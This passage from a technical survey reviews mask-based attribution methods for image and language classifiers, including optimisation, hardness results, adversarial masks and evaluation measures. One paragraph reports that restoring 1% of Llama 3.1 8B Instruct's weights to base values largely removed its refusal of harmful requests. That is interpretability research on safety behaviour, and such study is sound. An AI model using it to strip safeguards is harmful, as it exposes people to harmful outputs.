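The paper's other solution is to optimise the ranking directly. For a given order, it computes the squared change from keeping the top feature, the top two, and so on up to all but one, and searches for the order with the lowest average. For the three features, an order that starts with A has a change of 0.16 at both sizes, so its average is 0.16. Starting with B and then C gives 1 and 0, an average of 0.5. The best order therefore starts with A, so its top two features are not the best pair, B and C. If masks of size 2 had more than 84% of the weight in the average, the order B, C, A would have the lowest average instead. The ranking therefore depends on an assumption about which sizes matter,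 and that assumption can't be derived from the classifier or the image.

Searching through orders is computationally demanding. The method represents an order as a table with one row and one column for every input element, and allows weighted averages of orders so that Frank-Wolfe can move gradually between them. The table has 614,656 entries for an MNIST image and would need about 22.7 billion for an STL-10 image, and the paper reports no such orderings for STL-10. The optimised order did best overall on MNIST, but the test measures almost exactly the quantity that the optimisation minimised.

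### Matryoshka attribution

In *Matryoshka Attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) learn one set of scores for all mask sizes together. They work mainly with language models and rank internal components, such as attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. The method uses pairs of prompts with different correct answers. A component's mask value α blends its output on one prompt with its output on the other, as a pixel's mask value blends the pixel with its replacement.

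Each component has a learned score that starts at zero. At each training step, the method draws a random budget k, adds the same constant to all the scores, and passes the results through a sigmoid, which turns each one into a mask value between 0 and 1. It chooses the constant so that the mask values add up to k. If three components have scores of 2, 0 and −2, a budget of 1 gives mask values of about 0.71, 0.25 and 0.04, and a budget of 2 gives about 0.96, 0.75 and 0.29. The method then runs the masked model and adjusts the scores to favour the original answer.

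Raising the budget k raises every mask value and never changes their order, so the masks are nested by construction, like the Russian dolls in the name. The method has no size penalty and no λ to tune. The distribution of k plays the role of the weights in the three-feature example. When Arora and colleagues drew small budgets more often, small selections improved but the average over all sizes got worse.

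The gradient for a component's score is closely related to gradient times input:

slope of the loss for component i = αᵢ(1 − αᵢ)(Gᵢ − Ḡ).

Here Gᵢ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the component's output in the masked run, times the difference between the component's own value and its replacement. Gradient times input is the special case in which the replacement is zero and nothing is masked. Ḡ is a weighted average of the G values, so a component's score rises only if restoring it lowers the loss by more than average. The factor αᵢ(1 − αᵢ) is largest at αᵢ = 0.5, so it concentrates learning on components near the edge of the selection. For the three mask values at a budget of 1, the factor is about 0.21, 0.19 and 0.04.

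At the first step, all N components have the same mask value, t = k/N. Averaged over random budgets, the first plain gradient step gives a version of integrated gradients that subtracts the mean and weights each point on the path by 6t(1 − t), so runs with t near 1/2 count most and those with t near 0 or 1 count almost nothing. Later steps differ from integrated gradients because the mask values are no longer equal.

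The method scored 5.6 on the secret test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests rankings of language-model components. The runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark keeps the top-ranked components, replaces the others, and divides the resulting difference between two answers' logits by the full model's difference. A selection that reproduced the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means the selected components favour the original answer far more strongly than the whole model does. Under the squared objective, most of that logit difference would count as error.

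Arora and colleagues point out that the benchmark's measure has no upper limit and gives most of its weight to large selections. They add a second measure, compactness, which is based on how often the original answer still beats the alternative and gives more weight to small selections. On validation data, with attention heads and other whole components, Matryoshka attribution averaged 2.06 on the benchmark's measure and 0.48 on compactness, while integrated gradients with ten steps averaged 1.30 and 0.47. The advantage thus comes mostly from strengthening the answer rather than from finding smaller selections that preserve it.

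Arora and colleagues also measured nesting directly by training separate masks at many sizes with two older mask-learning methods. On average, 97% of a smaller mask reappeared in the larger ones for one method and 90% for the other. Separate masks have more freedom than nested ones, so with perfect optimisation they should do at least as well at every size. They did slightly worse on the benchmark's measure and took about 50 times as much computation. This suggests that, for these models, nesting limits performance little compared with the difficulty of training the masks, although some of the separate masks may have been smaller than their size limit allowed.

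The method can also rank changes to a model's weights. Arora and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find which weight changes between the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and its chat version, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, make the chat model refuse harmful requests. Restoring 1% of the weights to their base values raised the chat model's score on a test of harmful compliance from 2.6 to 84.0, while its accuracy on school mathematics fell only from 81.0% to 79.5%.

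The only test on a photograph used one of a dog and a cat, cut into 196 patches. The method replaced each removed patch with its mean colour and ranked the patches by their effect on the logit for "basenji", a breed of dog, minus the logit for "Siamese cat". Training took about 30 seconds. The dog's face and paws ranked highest and the cat's face and ears lowest, as expected, since hiding the cat raises the difference. Keeping 2% of the patches, or about four, was enough to make "basenji" the top class. Arora and colleagues treat this as a check that the method also runs on vision transformers, since a single image cannot show how well it ranks pixels in general.

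## Finding the minimum

The score, the replacement and the budget determine which mask is best, but not how to find it. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 2^50,176 binary masks, too many for any computer to try. A large number of candidates does not by itself make a problem hard, since the linear example has infinitely many soft masks and a simple threshold rule still gives the best one. But nobody has found a comparable rule for masks whose entries must be 0 or 1, even for a linear score.

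### Subset sum in a linear score

Suppose the score is a sum of contributions c₁, …, cₙ plus a constant, and zero is the replacement. Removing a set R of features lowers the score by the total of their contributions, so the squared change is

(Σ cᵢ over all i in R)².

This is zero exactly when the contributions in R add up to zero. We can therefore remove something without changing the score if and only if some non-empty subset of the numbers c₁, …, cₙ sums to zero. Deciding whether such a subset exists is called the subset-sum problem.

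For example, let six features contribute 17, 11, 5, −3, −9 and −14, for a score of 7. Of the 63 non-empty sets, only the one containing 17, −3 and −14 sums to zero. Removing those three leaves 11 + 5 − 9 = 7. The mask discards the 17, the strongest evidence for the class, because the −3 and −14 cancel it. If the −3 were −4, no set would sum to zero and we would have to keep all six features.

The equivalence also holds in the other direction. Given any list of whole numbers, we can build a linear classifier with those numbers as weights and explain its score on an input of all ones. A fast method for finding the smallest binary mask with zero change would therefore solve every subset-sum problem. Subset sum is NP-complete: a proposed answer is easy to check, but a fast algorithm for finding answers would also give fast algorithms for thousands of other problems, which researchers have sought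 for decades without success. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture P ≠ NP, which implies that no such algorithm exists.

A size penalty does not make the problem easier. If the contributions are whole numbers and λ is below 1/n, any mask that changes the score has an objective value of at least 1, while the full mask has a value below 1. The best mask therefore leaves the score unchanged, and it is smaller than the full mask exactly when some non-empty set of contributions sums to zero.

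The argument applies only when the contributions include both signs and have many digits. For small whole numbers, a table of all the reachable sums gives the answer quickly. If a small error in the score is acceptable, we can round the contributions first and use such a table. Maximising a linear score with a fixed number of features is easier still, because it only requires sorting the features by contribution. For a real network, the main difficulty is that the effect of one pixel depends on which others the mask keeps.

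### Hardness for neural networks

Macdonald and colleagues studied how hard the rate-distortion problem is for classifiers whose d inputs and single output are each 0 or 1. They fill in each removed input with a fair coin flip. They call a set of kept inputs δ-relevant if the output stays the same with probability at least δ, which is equivalent to a distortion of at most (1 − δ)/2. For δ from 1/2 up to but not including 1, deciding whether a δ-relevant set of at most k inputs exists is complete for the class NP^PP, which theorists assume to be much harder than NP.

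The "NP" comes from the search through subsets and the "PP" from checking a single subset, which requires counting the fills that leave the output unchanged. The difficulty of checking matters less in practice. *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions* (2019), a companion paper by the same group, attributes it to borderline cases, such as telling a probability of 0.9 from one of 0.8999999. If we tolerate an error of 0.01 in the estimated probability, about 26,500 random fills are enough for 99% confidence, however many pixels the image has. With a single fixed replacement, checking a mask takes one run of the classifier. The search through subsets remains hard in both cases.

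Macdonald and colleagues also rule out finding a set that is only slightly larger than the smallest. Their proof embeds a logical formula in a classifier. Suppose the formula has ten true-or-false variables and δ is 0.9. The classifier's inputs are seven copies of each variable, 70 in all, plus a block of a million more. It outputs 1 if the whole block is 1 or if the formula holds, where a variable counts as true only when all seven of its copies are 1. The input to explain is 1 everywhere, so the output is 1.

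If some assignment makes the formula true, we can fix the copies of its true variables and leave everything else random. Each of the other variables is false unless all seven of its copies are 1, which happens with probability 1/128, so the output stays at 1 with probability at least 0.92. Fixing at most 70 inputs is therefore enough. If no assignment makes the formula true, only the block can produce a 1, and all of its million inputs must stay fixed. An algorithm that could distinguish an answer near 70 from one near a million would therefore decide whether the formula can be true, which is another NP-complete problem.

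Lengthening the block widens the gap. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a set within a factor of d^(1−α) of the smallest, for any α between 0 and 1. Keeping all d inputs explains nothing, yet it is always within a factor of d, so no efficient algorithm can guarantee a much better result.

These are worst-case results. Networks of moderate size can represent such classifiers, so no efficient method can have a good guarantee for all networks, but a network trained on photographs need not encode a logic puzzle. Macdonald and colleagues suggest either restricting the problem or using heuristics, and they choose heuristics. We can measure the squared change of a mask that a heuristic finds, but we usually can't be sure that no smaller mask does as well.

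### Gradient descent on soft masks

The standard heuristic is projected gradient descent on a soft mask, which repeatedly adjusts the mask to lower the cost while keeping every entry between 0 and 1. Macdonald and colleagues start with every entry at 0.2 and stop where no small change lowers the cost. This point may be only a local minimum, and a much better mask may exist elsewhere.

The earlier three-feature score shows how this happens. It is the larger of 0.6x_A and x_B x_C, with all three features equal to 1. Let λ be 0.1 and follow the gradient from two starting points:

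| Every entry starts at | Final mask (A, B, C) | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | (1, 0, 0) | 0.26 |
| 0.9 | (0, 0.97, 0.97) | 0.20 |

If all multipliers start at 0.2, A supplies 0.12 and the pair B and C only 0.04, so the score depends on A alone. The gradient then raises A, while the size penalty lowers B and C to zero. If they all start at 0.9, the pair supplies 0.81 and A only 0.54, so B and C rise and A falls to zero. Any uniform start below 0.6 leads to the worse mask, which keeps only A, and a viewer would conclude that the classifier relies on this weak cue.

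Starting from the full mask is also a problem because the squared change has zero slope there. Starting from an empty mask can be just as bad. For the AND score x₁x₂, raising one entry has no effect while the other is 0, so the slope is zero and the penalty keeps the mask empty. We can run the search from several starting points and keep the result with the lowest objective value, but this multiplies the running time and still doesn't guarantee that we find the minimum. Extremal perturbations and the Frank-Wolfe method also follow gradients, so they have the same weakness.

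### I-GOS and the integrated gradient

In *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) proposed I-GOS to avoid poor local minima. Like Fong and Vedaldi's method, it looks for a deletion mask. It minimises the class score plus two penalties, for the amount removed and the roughness of the mask. A mask value of 1 keeps a pixel and 0 replaces it with a heavy blur.

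I-GOS uses the fact that the score is lowest near the empty mask, which blurs the whole picture. Only the penalties rule that mask out as the answer. I-GOS averages the score's gradient over about 20 points on the straight line from the current mask to the empty one, as integrated gradients does between an image and its reference, rather than taking the gradient only at the current mask. It uses ordinary gradients for the two penalties.

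Suppose a single feature with mask value m gives a score of 2m, capped at 1, and the penalty for removing it is 0.1(1 − m). At m = 1 the score is flat, so only the penalty affects ordinary gradient descent, which stays at m = 1, where the score and penalty sum to 1. I-GOS uses the average slope over the whole line from m = 1 to m = 0. This average is positive because the score has a slope of 2 below m = 0.5, so I-GOS lowers m. It can reach m = 0, where the sum is 0.1.

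Each I-GOS step needs about 20 gradients instead of one, so the method first tries a large step and shortens it until the objective falls enough. On ResNet50, it converged after 13 steps on average and took 5.6 to 6.1 seconds per image on one graphics card, depending on the resolution of the mask. Fong and Vedaldi's method, with up to 500 steps, took 14.2 to 17.0 seconds.

In two examples from Qi and colleagues, Fong and Vedaldi's method highlighted a person in a picture of a yawl, a type of sailing boat, and grass in a picture of an impala. They blame bad local minima. The maps alone cannot show this, since a classifier may really use grass to recognise impalas. The final values of the objective are better evidence. With the VGG19 network and masks of 28 by 28 values, the averages were:

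| Weights of the size and roughness penalties | Fong and Vedaldi's method | I-GOS |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 and 0.2 | 0.335 | 0.224 |
| 0.1 and 2 | 0.486 | 0.374 |
| 1 and 20 | 0.679 | 0.610 |

Both methods minimise the same objective here, so ordinary descent must often have stopped short of the minimum. I-GOS may have too.

Because the search uses the averaged slope, it no longer follows the gradient of its objective, and Qi and colleagues cannot prove that it converges. They do show that for a quadratic function whose minimum is at the end of the line, the averaged gradient points the same way as the ordinary one and is about half as long. In their experiments the method never diverged, though it sometimes stopped at a local minimum. It also tended to work badly when the classifier was wrong or gave the class a probability below 0.01.

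Qi and colleagues tested only deletion masks. For the squared objective, the known minimum of the score term is the full mask, so the line would have to run to the full mask instead. This would help with the AND score, because between the empty and the full mask, the score term falls as either entry rises.

### Opti-CAM's restricted search

Another way to simplify the search is to allow fewer masks. Opti-CAM uses the feature maps of one layer, which are small grids that record where the network detected each of its learned patterns. Zhang and colleagues build the mask in four steps:

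1. Give each feature map a weight, using a softmax so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.
2. Add up the weighted maps.
3. Enlarge the sum to the size of the image and rescale its values so that it can serve as a mask.
4. Multiply the image by the mask, run the classifier, and adjust the weights to raise the logit of the class.

The search repeats these steps for each image, and only the weights change. Opti-CAM does not use the regularisation that a free mask needs, because feature maps tend to be smooth at the scale of the image. The last feature maps of ResNet50 are 7 by 7 grids, so any mask built from them depends on only 49 numbers, although the layer has 2,048 maps to weight.

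This excludes every mask that the feature maps cannot form. In the earlier 2 by 2 image, the score stayed at 1 when the lower left pixel was at half strength. If one feature map covers the whole left column evenly and the other covers only the right column, no weighting can dim the lower left pixel without also dimming the upper left one. The search can still end in a local minimum, because the classifier's response to the weights may not be bowl-shaped.

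Opti-CAM has no size penalty or budget either. On ImageNet with ResNet50, its masks lowered the class probability by 1.5% on average, compared with 38.1% for extremal perturbations. But a trivial mask that Zhang and colleagues include as a check lowered it by 0.8%, so a small drop does not show that a mask is selective. Opti-CAM's masks raised the probability for 92.8% of the images, an increase the squared objective would penalize.

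When Zhang and colleagues restored pixels from most to least important according to each map, Opti-CAM scored worse than extremal perturbations (62.0 against 70.7). They object that this test favours small, compact maps. The objection is fair for a method that only aims to raise the logit, but the optimal multiplier also requires a small mask.

### Training a network to predict the mask

All of these methods start a new search for every image. Dabkowski and Gal instead trained a second network, the masker, to output a mask directly from an image and a class. They trained it to minimise the average of their four-term objective over 250,000 ImageNet images. The trained masker produces each mask in a single pass and processes more than 100 images per second. Optimising the same objective separately for each image normally takes more than 100 steps.

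When the masker always received the correct class during training, it learned to ignore the class and mask the most prominent object. Dabkowski and Gal therefore gave it a false class 30% of the time and then penalised only the mask's area, so that an empty mask was optimal. They also varied the replacement at random between a blurred copy and a noisy flat colour, to prevent the masker from adapting to one of them.

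The masker's output is not guaranteed to be optimal for an individual image, because its weights are trained to minimise the average loss over all the training images. It may therefore miss evidence that the classifier rarely uses. Suppose a classifier usually recognises a class by the object but relies on a printed caption in a few pictures. A masker that always marks the object will have a low average loss but be wrong about those few pictures. Dabkowski and Gal acknowledge that the masker may have biases of its own.

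They also see an advantage in predicting the mask with a network, because a mask optimised for one image can overfit to it, while a network has to find patterns that work across many images. One can measure how much worse the predicted mask is than an optimised one by starting gradient descent from it and recording how far the objective falls.

A masker is also specific to one classifier, so explaining a new model means training another masker. Phang and colleagues looked for ways to do this with less computation. Their masker has only two layers and takes the classifier's internal activations as input, but not the class. The classifier's late layers were the most useful. On held-out training images, a masker that used the last two of five groups of layers had a localisation error of 36.1%, compared with 48.2% for one that used only the first.

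The masker needs few examples because the classifier has already learned most of what the task requires. When trained on ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, the masker had a localisation error of 38.5%. This was 0.7 points worse than training on all the images for the same number of steps, and 2.7 points worse than the fully trained masker. Using 125 images from each of 100 classes gave a worse result despite the larger total, so the variety of classes mattered more than the number of images. Training still took as many steps as one pass through all of ImageNet, reusing each image more than a hundred times, so the saving is mostly in the number of images.

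A more serious limitation is that Phang and colleagues obtained these figures by training the masker against a changing pool of classifiers, which continued to learn from masked images. Such a masker learns to find regions that any classifier could use, and they warn that it may be unsuitable for interpreting a specific one. With the classifier held fixed, the best localisation error on the held-out training images was 35.7%, against 33.2% with the pool. Localisation error is based on overlap with objects, so neither figure measures how close the predicted masks come to the minimum of the objective.

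### SMUG and exact minimisation

A constraint solver takes logical and arithmetic conditions and finds values that satisfy them or proves that none exist. Some solvers can also find the solution with the smallest total, which would guarantee that a binary mask is minimal. In *Scaling Symbolic Methods Using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation*, Sahoo, Venugopalan and colleagues (2020) first tried this on a complete network. They used the solver to look for the smallest mask that keeps the correct digit ahead of the other nine, which is a weaker requirement than preserving the score.

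The network was tiny, with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons, and the images were MNIST digits. The solver had up to 60 minutes per image. According to the detailed results in the appendix, it finished 34 of 100 images, taking 35.6 minutes on average, but none of the 19 images of a 0 or a 3. The count of solved images in the main text is 41.

SMUG, a method for larger networks, gives the solver only the first layer. It uses integrated gradients to find the 3,000 first-layer neurons that contribute most to the class score. The solver then looks for the smallest binary mask that keeps each neuron's output above a fraction γ of its original value. Each neuron's value before the rectifier is a weighted sum of pixels, so every condition is linear. To save time, each mask entry covers a 4-by-4 block of pixels, which leaves 3,136 entries for an ImageNet picture.

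On 3,304 ImageNet images with GoogLeNet, the masks kept 17.7% of the picture on average, compared with 43.3% if every pixel that feeds into the chosen neurons were kept. The solver's minimum is exact for the conditions it is given, but those conditions leave out all the later layers, so the network may assign the masked picture to a different class. Sahoo and colleagues consider this omission an advantage because the search never requires the network to classify an unnatural masked image.

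The conditions are also loose. For ImageNet, Sahoo and colleagues set γ to 0, so a neuron only has to stay above zero. One of their example conditions, for a neuron that reads nine blocks, is

99.53m₁ − 58.37m₂ + 4.88m₃ − 141.25m₄ + 639.97m₅ + 10.29m₆ − 9.66m₇ + 20.30m₈ − 25.19m₉ − 0.58 > 0.

With all nine blocks, the left side is 539.92. Keeping only the third block gives 4.30, which still satisfies the condition although the neuron has lost more than 99% of its signal. Any of the five blocks with a positive weight would satisfy it alone, so this condition by itself does not favour the fifth, which supplies most of the signal. Two of the five example conditions hold for an empty mask because their constant term is positive. A higher γ would preserve more of each neuron's signal. In the experiments with γ at 0.5 and 0.9, the masks were larger and the solver finished sooner.

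## Masks that keep the score without showing the evidence

A better search does not always give a better explanation. When a mask has one free value per pixel, the mask's pattern becomes part of the image the classifier scores. The search can therefore find an adversarial mask, which changes or holds the score by exploiting the classifier's quirks rather than by selecting evidence for the class.

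### How a mask adds to the picture

If four neighbouring pixels of clear sky each have a brightness of 0.8, multiplying them by the mask (1, 0.25, 1, 0.25) gives 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 and 0.2. The mask has added stripes that were not in the image. If a classifier measures stripes by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, its score rises from 0 to 1.8.

A mask with soft values and zero as the replacement can turn a grey image into any picture that is nowhere brighter than the original. Setting mᵢ = yᵢ / xᵢ darkens a pixel from xᵢ to yᵢ. A blank white wall can thus become almost any black-and-white photograph. Colour images are slightly more restrictive, because one mask value scales all three channels and so changes a pixel's brightness but not its hue. A size penalty does not rule out such drawings, because on a bright background a mask can outline an object by keeping only a few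 pixels.

The usual search for a mask follows the gradient of the score, as do many methods for making adversarial examples, and it readily finds patterns that affect the classifier but mean nothing to a person. A random mask is unlikely to contain such a pattern.

### Swirls on a cup and marks in the sky

Fong and Vedaldi ran into this problem with their deletion masks, which minimise

f(Φ(x, m)) + λ Σ (1 − mᵢ).

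Here f is the softmax probability of the class, and Φ(x, m) is the image with its masked part replaced by a constant colour, noise or blur. The sum penalises the amount removed. For preservation masks, the paper proposes minimising λ Σ mᵢ − f(Φ(x, m)) instead.

Two masks went wrong on images that GoogLeNet had classified correctly with high confidence. One added intricate swirls along the rim of a cup. The other should have removed a pole, but left it standing and added sharp marks in the sky. GoogLeNet misclassified both edited images, but neither mask shows what the network had recognised in the originals.

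Fong and Vedaldi blame these masks on relying on a single altered image, which may be unlike the photographs the network learned from. Altering the image with a constant colour or noise causes more trouble than blurring it, because sharp contrasts are then easier to create.

They added three restrictions, which many later methods share:

- A coarse mask. The search adjusts only 28 by 28 values, which the method enlarges eightfold and blurs. This leaves 784 free values instead of 50,176, and rules out stripes one pixel wide.
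- A total-variation penalty. It works like Dabkowski and Gal's, but cubes the differences between neighbouring mask values instead of squaring them. A drop from 1 to 0 in one step costs 1, while the same drop in four equal steps costs 0.0625, so gradual edges are much cheaper.
- Random shifts. At each step, the method shifts the mask against the image by up to three pixels and minimises the average score. A pattern that works only in exact alignment with the image then loses its effect.

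The full objective is

λ₁ Σ (1 − mᵢ) + λ₂ Σ |∇mᵢ|³ + E[f(Φ(shifted x, m))],

where ∇mᵢ is the local change in the mask and E is the average over shifts. They set λ₁ to 0.0001 and λ₂ to 0.01 and ran 300 steps. The settings listed for the failed pole mask include the same λ₂, which suggests that the smoothness penalty alone was not enough.

To check the result, they blurred the finished masks further, thresholded them to make them binary, and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images with each of the three replacements. The class probability fell quickly with all three, although the search had used only blur. A mask that worked only because of its exact pattern, or only with one kind of replacement, would probably have failed this test.

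### What smoothness costs

Requiring a smooth mask also prevents it from isolating real evidence that is fine or scattered. Suppose a classifier recognises a power line by a wire one pixel wide that crosses a 224-pixel image. If each mask value controls a block of 8 by 8 pixels, the mask has to keep 1,792 pixels to show the 224 that matter, and a viewer cannot tell from the mask which pixels are wire and which are the surrounding sky.

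Fong and Vedaldi found that their masks also often failed on small objects, and they attribute this to the size and smoothness penalties. In the pointing game on COCO, a set of photographs with many small objects, their maps hit the right object 37.5% of the time. Blurring one soft-edged circle at a time, with no optimisation, reached 45.4%.

Strong smoothing can move the mask to the wrong place. *Ablation Path Saliency* (Sagemüller and Verdier, 2022) optimises a sequence of masks that gradually replaces an image with a blurred copy, and smooths every mask after each step. On a photograph of a dog, heavy smoothing pushed the mask into a corner. The mask still covered enough of the head to keep the label, but its brightest point was in front of the nose.

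They suspect that the optimization favored the corner because a mask's edge is penalized only where it falls inside the image. The geometry supports this, since a quarter disc in a corner has only half as much edge inside the image as a full disc of the same area in the middle.

Sagemüller and Verdier know of no way to tell in advance how much smoothing an image needs, but they found that the disappearance of suspiciously high scores is a useful sign. With little smoothing, many of their mask sequences had such scores, which they attribute to adversarial masks. On 100 COCO images, these high-scoring sequences disappeared once the smoothing filter reached a width of 5 pixels, and accuracy in the pointing game peaked at 7. For another version of their objective, this sign was useful only after they suppressed the borders of the maps, because smoothing kept pushing the masks there.

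### Masking wavelets instead of pixels

CartoonX, the method in *Cartoon Explanations of Image Classifiers*, masks an image's wavelet coefficients instead of its pixels. It first rewrites the image as a sum of wavelets, which are small wave patterns at different positions and scales. Each wavelet has a coefficient that gives its strength. The mask multiplies these coefficients, and the inverse transform turns the result back into an image.

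For example, the simplest system, Haar wavelets, describes a row of four pixels by its average and the differences within it. If the pixels are 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and 0.2, the average is 0.5, with the left half 0.3 above it and the right half 0.3 below. The two left pixels lie 0.1 above and below their own average, and the two right pixels are equal. If the mask removes the 0.1 detail, the row becomes 0.8, 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, which keeps the main edge but loses the fine detail. The right half's detail coefficient is 0 and stays 0 whatever the mask value, so this mask cannot add stripes there, although a pixel mask could.

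In one version, CartoonX minimises the expected squared change in the class probability plus a penalty on the sum of the mask entries. The resulting mask is the optimal multiplier for wavelet coefficients instead of pixels. CartoonX replaces the removed coefficients with random noise matched to each scale. Using three other measures of change made no significant difference to the pictures, but using zeros instead of noise made the pictures much less meaningful.

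The result is a simplified grey picture that must be read differently from a heat map. Fine detail takes many more coefficients than a large smooth area. Any fine detail that remains therefore helped preserve the score enough to justify the coefficients it took, and any detail that has blurred away was unnecessary. A smooth area may remain simply because it takes so few coefficients.

CartoonX's most striking examples are mistakes by the classifier. A network gave the label "diaper" to a photograph of a man holding a dog, and in the CartoonX picture he seems to be holding a baby. A dog on a leopard-patterned armchair was classified as an "Egyptian cat", with the chair supplying the cat's body and legs, and a striped sweater was classified as a "screw".

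These readings are plausible, but the pictures alone cannot confirm them. CartoonX searches for a simplified image that keeps the "diaper" probability. Blurring a dog until it resembles a baby may achieve that whether or not the network responded to a baby-like shape in the original. CartoonX also produced some pictures that nobody could interpret, and it is hard to tell whether the method failed or the network used evidence that means nothing to people.

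### Counting the edges that a mask adds

*Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues, 2022) develops ShearletX from CartoonX. ShearletX uses shearlets, elongated patterns that also vary in direction, so a few of them can represent a slanted edge that would need many wavelets. It maximises the expected class probability, with one penalty on the mask and another on the total brightness of the image the mask leaves. The brightness penalty removes the blurry areas that CartoonX keeps because they add little to its penalty. The objective is signed, like Opti-CAM's.

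Kolek and colleagues proved that masking shearlet coefficients cannot create new edges in an idealised image with infinitely fine detail. Where such an image has no edge in a given direction, the coefficients for that direction shrink faster than any power of the scale as the shearlets get smaller. The mask multiplies them by numbers between 0 and 1, so they still shrink at least that fast and no edge appears. They proved a similar result for wavelets.

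On a real pixel grid, these results hold only approximately. If we remove the fine Haar details from the even ramp 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, we get 0.15, 0.15, 0.35, 0.35, and the step in the middle doubles from 0.1 to 0.2. Kolek and colleagues therefore also measured the added edges directly:

hallucination score = edge pixels in the masked image but not in the original / edge pixels in the original.

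On a photograph of a barn, a pixel mask without smoothness constraints produced an artificial barn and got a very high hallucination score. The methods were then compared on 500 ImageNet images with ResNet18, a smaller relative of ResNet50. Unconstrained pixel masks again had extremely high scores, while extremal perturbations, which are very smooth, scored close to zero. ShearletX scored moderately higher than these smooth masks on average, but its highest scores were far below those of the unconstrained masks.

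Kolek and colleagues also divided the share of the class probability that a mask keeps by the share of the image's information that it keeps. ShearletX beat the smooth masks on all three of their measures of information. When the measure was entropy, however, the unconstrained pixel masks did best, and Kolek and colleagues had disqualified those for their hallucinations. Adversarial masks can thus do well on a test based on getting a high score from little input. Another weakness is that the ratio is the same for a mask that keeps 45% of the probability with 5% of the information as for one that keeps 90% with 10%.

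ShearletX can separate overlapping patterns. In a picture of a child playing a harp, it kept the harp and removed the child, which a smooth pixel mask could not do. It took about 54 seconds per image, compared with 12 for extremal perturbations.

A mask with a low hallucination score can still mislead, because removing edges can also change what a picture shows. For example, erasing the left side of an 8 leaves a 3 and adds hardly any new edges. Kolek and colleagues report that ShearletX revealed the "crab" that a network detected in some coat hangers and the "iron" that it detected in a football. The edges are real, but the masking method selected which ones to keep, and similar selection might produce a crab shape from many tangles of wire.

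### Learning how smooth the mask should be

The search can also choose the amount of smoothing itself. MaRC, a method for text and images by Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, gives each word or pixel i a weight wᵢ and a width σᵢ. The mask value at position j is

mⱼ = sigmoid(Σ wᵢ exp(−d(i, j)² / σᵢ)),

where d(i, j) is the distance between the two positions. With a width of 1, a weight has 37% of its strength one position away and 2% two positions away. With a width of 9, it still has 37% three positions away. The objective rewards large widths but does not require them, so a mask can have a sharp boundary where that helps. Fong and Vedaldi's coarse grid cannot.

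MaRC's objective, like Dabkowski and Gal's, scores both the kept and the removed part, but its size penalty is the square of the average mask value. For images, it also penalises differences between neighbouring pixels and averages over several replacements.

Brinner and Zarrieß tested MaRC on film reviews, using a language model that labels each review positive or negative. They compared its masks with the words and passages that human annotators had marked as reasons for the label. They also measured how much the class probability fell when they kept only the top-ranked words and when they removed them, averaging over 19 cut-offs from 5% to 95%.

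| Method | Match with marked words | Match with marked passages | Fall when keeping top words (lower is better) | Fall when removing top words (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 | 0.028 | 0.518 |
| Without the reward for width | 0.447 | 0.091 | 0.036 | 0.535 |
| Without the removed-part term | 0.396 | 0.123 | 0.052 | 0.304 |
| Without the size penalty | 0.349 | 0.046 | 0.120 | 0.266 |
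| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 | 0.022 | 0.415 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.428 | 0.079 | −0.015 | 0.728 |

Removing the reward for width cuts the match with marked passages by almost half but hardly changes the effect on the classifier. In this experiment, smoothness mainly made the explanations more like people's.

On 500 ImageNet images with the ResNet-101 network, keeping only the top pixels lowered the probability less with MaRC than with Fong and Vedaldi's method (0.196 against 0.260). Removing the top pixels lowered it more with integrated gradients than with MaRC (0.641 against 0.612). Brinner and Zarrieß point out that integrated gradients often selects individual pixels spread across the image, which MaRC discourages.

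They explicitly assume that a good explanation consists of connected regions. They argue that the word "good" has a different effect after "not", so an explanation should include the words around "good", if only to show that no "not" precedes it. This is a sound argument about what a reader needs. But if a classifier merely counts the word "good", a connected passage makes its reasoning look better than it is.

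### Masks for the wrong label

Gupta, Saunshi and colleagues (2022), in *New Definitions and Evaluations for Saliency Methods*, gave an argument for smoothness that does not depend on what people find natural. It runs as follows:

1. The usual test keeps the highest-ranked pixels, turns the others grey and runs the classifier. If the label survives, we conclude that the kept pixels caused it.
2. That conclusion requires the grey pixels to carry no information, but their positions can form a pattern to which the classifier responds.
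3. If such patterns are strong enough, the same method can also find masks that support labels the classifier rejected.
4. A method of proof that can also prove false statements does not justify belief in the true ones.

A mask that preserves the right label is therefore convincing only if the method cannot find an equally good mask for a wrong label.

Two examples from CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes, show that a mask can sometimes produce a high score for a wrong label. On the unmasked images, the classifier gave the correct labels, "ship" and "bird", a probability of at least 0.99. It gave at most 0.00001 to "cat" for the ship and "frog" for the bird. Gupta and colleagues optimised a mask for each label and averaged that label's probability over all numbers of kept pixels. The averages were about 0.94 for "ship" and 0.90 for "bird", but also 0.18 for "cat" and 0.71 for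 "frog", even though the optimisation included a penalty to keep the masks smooth.

They borrowed two terms from logic. A proof system is complete if it can prove every true statement, and sound if it cannot prove a false one. Let f(x, a) be the probability of label a on the full image, and let g(x, a, m) be its average probability over all numbers of kept pixels, with the rest grey. For α and β of at most 1, a method is

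- α-complete if g(x, a, m) ≥ α f(x, a), and
- β-sound if g(x, a, m) ≤ f(x, a) / β.

The completeness score is g/f and the soundness score is f/g, each capped at 1. Thresholds limit the effect of very small probabilities. For both measures, an image's score is its worst score over the labels, and the overall score is the average over the images.

For one picture, the classifier gave "desk" a probability of 0.67 and "desktop computer" 0.13. With a weakly smoothed mask for "desk", the probability of "desk" averaged 0.70, so completeness was 1. But with the same method's mask for "desktop computer", the probability of "desktop computer" averaged 0.29, more than double the original, so soundness was about 0.44. With ten times the smoothness penalty, completeness fell only to 0.97 and soundness rose to 0.89.

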